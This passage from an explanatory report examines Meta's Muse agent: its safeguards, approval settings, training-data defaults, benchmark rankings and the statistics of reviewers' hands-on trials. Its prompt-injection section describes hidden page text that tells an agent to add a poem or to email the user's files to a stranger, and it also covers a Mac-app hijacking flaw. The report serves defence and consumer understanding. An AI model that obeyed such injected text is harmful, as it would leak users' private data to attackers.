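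Sentinel's task is probably the hardest, because a harmful request can look ordinary. An email to a landlord with a bank statement attached might be what the user wanted, or it might be a serious leak. Sentinel can ask the user, but then the protection depends on the user reading the request properly.

The reviews provide little evidence on most of this.

| Safeguard | What the reviewers reported |
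|---|---|
| Passwords hidden from the model | Wright typed in a login but couldn't see how the system handled it |
| Sentinel | Neither Wright nor TWiT mentions a request that it blocked |
| Approval for purchases | A shopping cart stopped for Sargent's approval |
| Approval for sending email | Not tested by Wright, who pasted his refund requests into web forms |
| One-time card numbers | Neither Wright nor TWiT reports a completed payment |
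| Record of Muse's actions | Sargent followed the day trip in the activity view |

Wright doesn't mention Muse asking for approval before it reserved his restaurant table and added the reservation to his calendar. He had just told it to do both, so Muse may have treated his instruction as approval.

Muse shows the user a record of its actions, but the user's employer may see nothing. Columbus reports that VentureBeat found no central view for a company's security staff. An employee could connect a work inbox to Muse without the company noticing.

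### Prompt injection

Suppose a user asks Muse for a banana bread recipe, and one of the pages it opens contains a line telling AI assistants to end their answer with a poem about walnuts. The line is in white text on a white background, so human visitors don't see it. Muse's software adds the page's text to the user's request, and the model reads both as one text. It can't reliably tell that the line came from a stranger and that it shouldn't obey it. The model may well ignore the line, but it could also obey it and add the poem.

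This is prompt injection, which Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. The poem is harmless, but TWiT gives the example of a hidden line that tells the agent to email the user's files to a stranger.

That attack works only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send something out or change something. The strangers' text carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants to steal, and sending is how the data gets out. Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

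The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the trick. For example, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or read everything but send nothing until its user has checked the draft. Either limit stops the attack but makes the assistant less convenient.

Wright's Muse appears to have had all three, so it needed supervision under Meta's rule. His Gmail inbox contained private data and, because anyone can write to it, text from strangers. Muse could also browse the web, make reservations and change his calendar.

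Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. It needs approval to make purchases and, by default, to send emails, but Sentinel has to handle the rest when nobody is watching. The reviews don't show whether Sentinel is reliable enough for this, because none of the reported tasks included a deliberate attack. According to Sheasha, Meta pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests that Meta expects some attacks to get through.

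On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious page. The October reviewers had decided what to connect before this report came out.

### The September flaw in the Mac app

Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the National Security Agency, disclosed a serious flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September, four days after its release. With the user's permission, the app can access local files, messages, notes and the calendar, so anyone who controls it may see this data too.

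Gonzales (2026) explains in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* that a flaw in Muse could have let malware already on a Mac hijack the agent and abuse the permissions its user had granted. In Wardle's demonstration, a hijacked Muse session revealed the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on the Tuesday. David Singleton, of Meta's AI division, stressed that the flaw didn't let anyone attack a Mac remotely. Wardle pointed out that an attacker could trick a user into giving them the initial access they needed. People do fall for such tricks, but the flaw was still less dangerous than one that requires no prior access.

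Columbus notes that the flaw affected the app through which the user gives Muse instructions, and didn't defeat the protections in Muse's cloud computer. Storing passwords separately still keeps the attacker from getting them, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the agent from using the accounts it can reach.

The fix came about three weeks before the two October reviews appeared. Sargent very likely knew about the flaw, since he co-hosts TWiT's *Tech News Weekly* (2026), which covered it on 24 September. That may be one reason he began with the settings, although TWiT doesn't say so.

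### What Meta can train on

Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models. Axios and TWiT both report that this setting is on by default, and Meta's launch post confirms that users can opt out.

According to TWiT, the setting also covers information from connected services, so it applies to a connected inbox. Meta says it removes some identifying details, such as names and email addresses. That helps, but an email about a rare illness in a small town could still identify someone without the name. People who write to a Muse user also have no say in the setting. Wright doesn't mention whether he changed the setting.

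Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its ad systems. Constantin calls this a policy rather than a property of the system, so users have to trust Meta to follow it. Meta planned to release a confidential version before the end of 2026 that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta couldn't read its contents.

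It is less clear what happens to code that subscribers open in Muse Code. The cheaper data-sharing tier suggests that developers who pay the standard usage-based price don't share their data, but the default for monthly subscriptions is unconfirmed. It's safer for subscribers to check their plan's terms before opening an employer's project.

### How often should Muse ask?

Wright points out that an agent is useful because it can do long jobs without a person approving every step, but the more freedom it has, the more likely it is to do something surprising.

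Approving every request would take the user five minutes if Muse opened 30 websites to plan a day trip and each approval took ten seconds. The interruptions are worse than the lost time, because the user has to stay near the phone until Muse finishes. VentureBeat's spreadsheet job took nine seconds, so a single approval could have doubled that.

Approval prompts cause the most trouble for scheduled jobs. If Sargent had chosen "Always ask" for web access, his Thursday news brief would presumably have paused at 9 am until he approved the first website. Meta acknowledges in its rule that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for jobs that run in the background.

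Frequent approval requests can also make people less careful. A user who has approved 50 harmless websites in a row will probably approve the next request without reading it, even if it is to email a bank statement. Meta's rule lists blind approval as one way a well-designed agent can still fail. A few well-timed requests may therefore protect the user better than dozens.

Sargent's advice to keep approvals on for purchases and sent emails is a sensible compromise for most people. Muse can search freely and stops to ask only when a mistake would be hard to undo. But this doesn't prevent harm from what Muse reads. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave in unexpected ways once people have given them a lot of personal data. The headline of a column in the business magazine *Inc.* complained that Muse read the columnist's private messages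 without being asked. Requiring approval for purchases wouldn't have prevented that, but not connecting the messages to Muse would have.

Users can also limit the damage by giving Muse an account that contains nothing valuable, as VentureBeat did. Muse then needs far fewer approvals because little can go wrong, but an empty inbox also gives it little information to work with.

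## How much can a few trials show beside benchmark scores?

A few trials can reveal an obstacle or prove that a job is possible, but they give only a rough idea of how often an agent succeeds. Benchmarks measure success rates much better because they test every model on the same large set of tasks and score them by the same rules. However, they leave out much of what frustrated the October reviewers, such as websites that block agents.

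Benchmark scores also do little to explain why Sargent got a plan for a pleasant Saturday while Wright got no flight. Muse Spark 1.3 probably did the work for both of them, and it was close to the best models available. It scored 48 on an index of general ability when the best models scored 53, according to a post by the testing company Artificial Analysis that the newsletter The Code archived.

### Meta's own benchmarks

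In its launch post, Meta claims state-of-the-art results for Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on key benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* that Meta tested them against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

For professional work, Meta used Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model must produce a finished piece of legal work from source documents and detailed instructions. SWE-Marathon tests whether a model can keep making progress on a long software project. Meta measured Active Focus with FocusBench.

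Legal work and long software projects are very different from booking a restaurant table. FocusBench sounds closer to the reviewers' errands, but *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) noted the day after the launch that nobody had published an independent test of Active Focus or Active Memory.

A company has an obvious reason to choose tests that suit its models when it launches them. It can also train a model so heavily on the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks that the model's scores rise faster than its general ability, which people in the field call "benchmaxxing". Meta raises this complaint itself and responds that Muse Wonder Full also does well on unfamiliar tasks, but its evidence comes from its own tests.

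### The independent ranking

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. According to Chen, the index used ten tests in mid-October, and Muse Wonder Full scored 56, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two points below Claude Opus 5.5. The standard Muse Wonder scored 52.

Other reports support the tie. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' post with Sonnet's score, and Le Recul found 56 for both models when it checked the company's figures on 15 October. Le Recul's check is useful because Chen also wrote that Muse Wonder Full was available in the Muse app, which contradicts Meta's announcement.

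The two models had the same total score, but each beat the other on five of the ten tests, so someone who cares about only one kind of work could find either of them clearly better. Le Recul reports that the two models, each in its own tool, scored 68.4 and 68.0 on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. Sonnet's much longer time per task may be partly due to how much it writes. When Sonnet came out, Artificial Analysis had not measured more output tokens per task from any other model.

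On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with version 5, removing three tests, adding two and upgrading three others. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the score. Keeping these private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score.

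| Model | October index (version 4.3) | New index (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or lower (inferred) |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 |

The score of 44 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), published on 9 November. The figure for Muse Wonder Full is an inference from the new ranking, in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Wonder Full, it can't have scored above 50. Muse Wonder Full did lead one of the nine tests, a knowledge-work test called GDP.pdf, with 33%.

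The scale changed with the tests, so Muse Wonder's drop from 52 to 44 doesn't mean that it got worse. The comparison with other models is more informative. Muse Wonder was one point behind GPT-6 Astra on the old index and 13 points behind on the new one. There is no sign that either model changed in those few weeks, so the choice of tests probably accounts for nearly all of the change in the gap.

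Meta's models may have suited the old tests better, whether or not Meta aimed for that. The new index also gives a lot of weight to science, which Meta didn't highlight at launch. Either way, a reader who saw only the October ranking would have thought Meta was closer to the front than it looked a month later.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so Meta's models are probably further from the top now than in the table.

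Benchmark scores also depend on the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much. Muse Wonder's score of 44 was also at maximum effort and cost $6.95 per task. At that price, a $20 monthly Muse plan would pay for about three tasks. It is unclear what effort setting the Muse app uses, but Meta probably can't afford the maximum for every routine request, such as a restaurant search.

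### Six successes and three failures

The hands-on tests weren't scored, but we can make a rough count. Suppose all six jobs in TWiT's written summary succeeded and all three of Wright's failed. How much could we learn from that about Muse's reliability?

In Sargent's case, if Muse has the same chance of success, *p*, on every job, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of six successes in a row is *p*⁶. That chance is 53% if *p* is 90% and 12% if *p* is 70%.

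Statisticians often treat a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. An agent that succeeds at each job with probability *p* succeeds at all six with probability *p*⁶, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.61. Six out of six would therefore be surprising if the true success rate were below 61%, so 61% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. An agent with a perfect record on six jobs could still fail more than one job in three.

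With a success rate of *p*, the chance of failing three times in a row is (1 − *p*)³, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.63. Wright's three failures are therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 63%.

The two ranges overlap slightly, between 61% and 63%, but an equally reliable agent would be unlikely to produce both reviewers' results by luck. An agent with a success rate of 62% would have about a 6% chance of Sargent's results and a 5% chance of Wright's. Multiplying these gives about a 0.3% chance of getting both.

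Fisher's exact test compares the two reviewers directly, without needing a value for *p*.

1. Put all nine jobs together. There are six successes and three failures.
2. Suppose that it made no difference who gave Muse the job. The three failures could then have fallen on any three of the nine jobs with equal probability.
3. Count the ways to choose three jobs from nine. There are (9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84.
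4. In only one of these do all three failures fall on Wright's jobs. The probability is 1/84, or about 0.012.

By the usual 5% standard, that would count as a real difference between the reviewers. However, Muse did book Wright a table, and if that counts as a success, only two failures remain. There are 36 ways to choose two jobs from nine, and in three of them both jobs are Wright's. The probability that both failures would be Wright's by chance is therefore 3/36, or about 0.083, which is too high to meet the standard.

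Other ways of counting are just as defensible. Wright used the refund emails that Muse wrote, so they could also count as a success. TWiT's episode page mentions a shopping cart job that stopped for Sargent's approval, which would be his seventh.

| How to count the jobs | Sargent | Wright | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Wright's jobs failed | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1/84 ≈ 0.012 |
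| The restaurant booking succeeded | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 3/36 ≈ 0.083 |
| The booking and the refund emails succeeded | 6 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| Shopping cart added, all of Wright's jobs failed | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 1/120 ≈ 0.008 |
| Shopping cart added, the booking succeeded | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 3/45 ≈ 0.067 |

The seventh job raises Sargent's lower bound only from 61% to 65%, but a single failure would change it far more. If the weekly news brief never arrived, his record would be five out of six and his lower bound would fall to about 42%.

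### Why the figures are only illustrative

The reviewers chose their jobs, but the calculation treats the jobs as a random sample. Sargent needed tasks that would work in a short episode for beginners, and Wright wanted help with his own refunds and flights. A 61% lower bound would apply to "jobs like Sargent's", which nobody has defined.

The jobs also had different success rates, but *p* is a single rate for all of them. Building a page that counts glasses of water is much easier than booking a flight with miles. Fisher's test might show that the difference between the reviewers was more than luck, but not what caused it. The most likely cause here is the airline barriers that only Wright ran into.

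Choosing which reviews to compare also affects the answer. Adding PYMNTS's three failed orders to Wright's would lower the probability to 1 in 924. Adding a few of the email jobs that Muse did well for other reviewers would raise it again, so someone with a strong opinion about Muse could find a pair of reviews to support it.

The scoring was also loose, because nobody decided in advance whether a restaurant over budget counts as a success. Benchmark designers have to settle such questions before the first run, and they are often strict. In FrontierCode 2.0, one of the coding tests in the new index, an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Under a rule like that, Wright's booking would be a failure, and some of Sargent's successes might be too if a ramen shop turned out to close early.

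A reviewer would need many more trials to establish high reliability. It takes 14 successes in a row to get the lower bound above 80%, 29 to get it above 90% and 59 to get it above 95%. An agent that buys plane tickets should probably meet the 95% standard, but testing that would take at least 59 bookings, which is impractical for a journalist.

### What benchmarks leave out

AutomationBench-AA is probably the closest test in the index to the reviewers' errands. According to The Code's archived post, agents carry out 657 business workflows in simulated apps, including Gmail and Slack, while following business rules. It counts for only 5% of the index.

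Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, another Meta model, both scored about 68% on it. Ember scores eight points lower on the index as a whole and costs about a fiftieth as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A model's overall rank may therefore be a poor guide to how much better it will do than another at everyday office jobs.

Simulated apps also don't block agents for commercial reasons. A benchmark that uses them doesn't test whether an airline will flag Muse's login as suspicious or whether Amazon will ask Meta to remove its store, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to check Wright's miles.

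Artificial Analysis has a good reason to use simulations. Live sites change, so two models tested a month apart would face different obstacles. The same model could do worse at booking a United flight after the airline's November ban than in October. A benchmark on live sites would partly measure airlines' policies, which matter a great deal to travelers but would make it impossible to tell which model was better.

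Benchmarks also usually don't measure how much patience the user needs. Artificial Analysis publishes costs and, for coding agents, times. But a score for finding a valid itinerary wouldn't reflect the long chat that frustrated Wright, and the agent would get credit even if the user had given up half an hour earlier.

Visual taste is hard to score too. FrontierCode grades an agent's change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, and they might accept a dated-looking page if it works.

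A tester could still measure taste by showing a few hundred people pairs of pages, without revealing which tool made which, and counting their votes. Journal du Net's verdict may be right, but it is the opinion of one professional who presumably knew which tool made each page.

Large benchmarks also have margins of error. If the 657 workflows were a random sample of office work, a score of 68% would be accurate to within about 3.6 percentage points either way. FrontierCode has only 132 tasks, so its margin for a score of 42% would be more than eight points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads that test by four. (All the models do the same tasks, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than this suggests.)

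### What hands-on tests leave out

A single run can't show whether a result came from ability or luck. Artificial Analysis runs each FrontierCode task three times, and its methodology lists five runs for each question in CritPt, a physics test. It asks each of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge, only once. That is fine for an average over so many questions, but it wouldn't show whether a model gets a particular question right every time.

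As far as we know, Sargent ran the ramen search once and Wright ran the restaurant search once. Repeating a job is the simplest improvement a reviewer could make, and repeating a restaurant search would take only a few minutes.

Repeated trials also show which tasks are too easy to be useful for comparison. Seven leading models solved 30 of the physics questions in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of the index. Sargent's water counter may also be too easy. If every leading agent can build it every time, his success shows that the job can be done but doesn't help anyone choose between agents.

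Some results need less repetition than others. United's ban applies to every bot every day, so asking Muse to check the miles ten times would probably produce ten refusals. One careful trial can be enough to reveal a barrier like this, even one that a benchmark with thousands of tasks would miss.

Reviewers have a harder time than benchmark organizations arranging equal conditions. In several of its tests, Artificial Analysis connects every model to the same software, Stirrup, so differences in scores should come mostly from the models. Wright and Sargent gave Muse different jobs in different places, and Muse had different information stored about each of them. Neither gave the same jobs to a rival agent.

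Journal du Net compared two products, but it's unclear which models they were running. A product comparison is often what a buyer wants, since people always use a model through some software, but it doesn't rank the models themselves. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, both score 36 on the main index, yet Artificial Analysis gives Muse Ember in Muse Code 46 for coding and Haiku in Claude Code 37. Some of that gap comes from the different mix of tests, and some may come from the tools.

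A magazine could get closer to both kinds of evidence by writing down ten errands, deciding in advance what counts as success, and giving each errand to two agents five times on live websites in the same week. At 20 minutes each, the 100 runs would take more than 33 hours, plus time to cancel any restaurant reservations the agents made.
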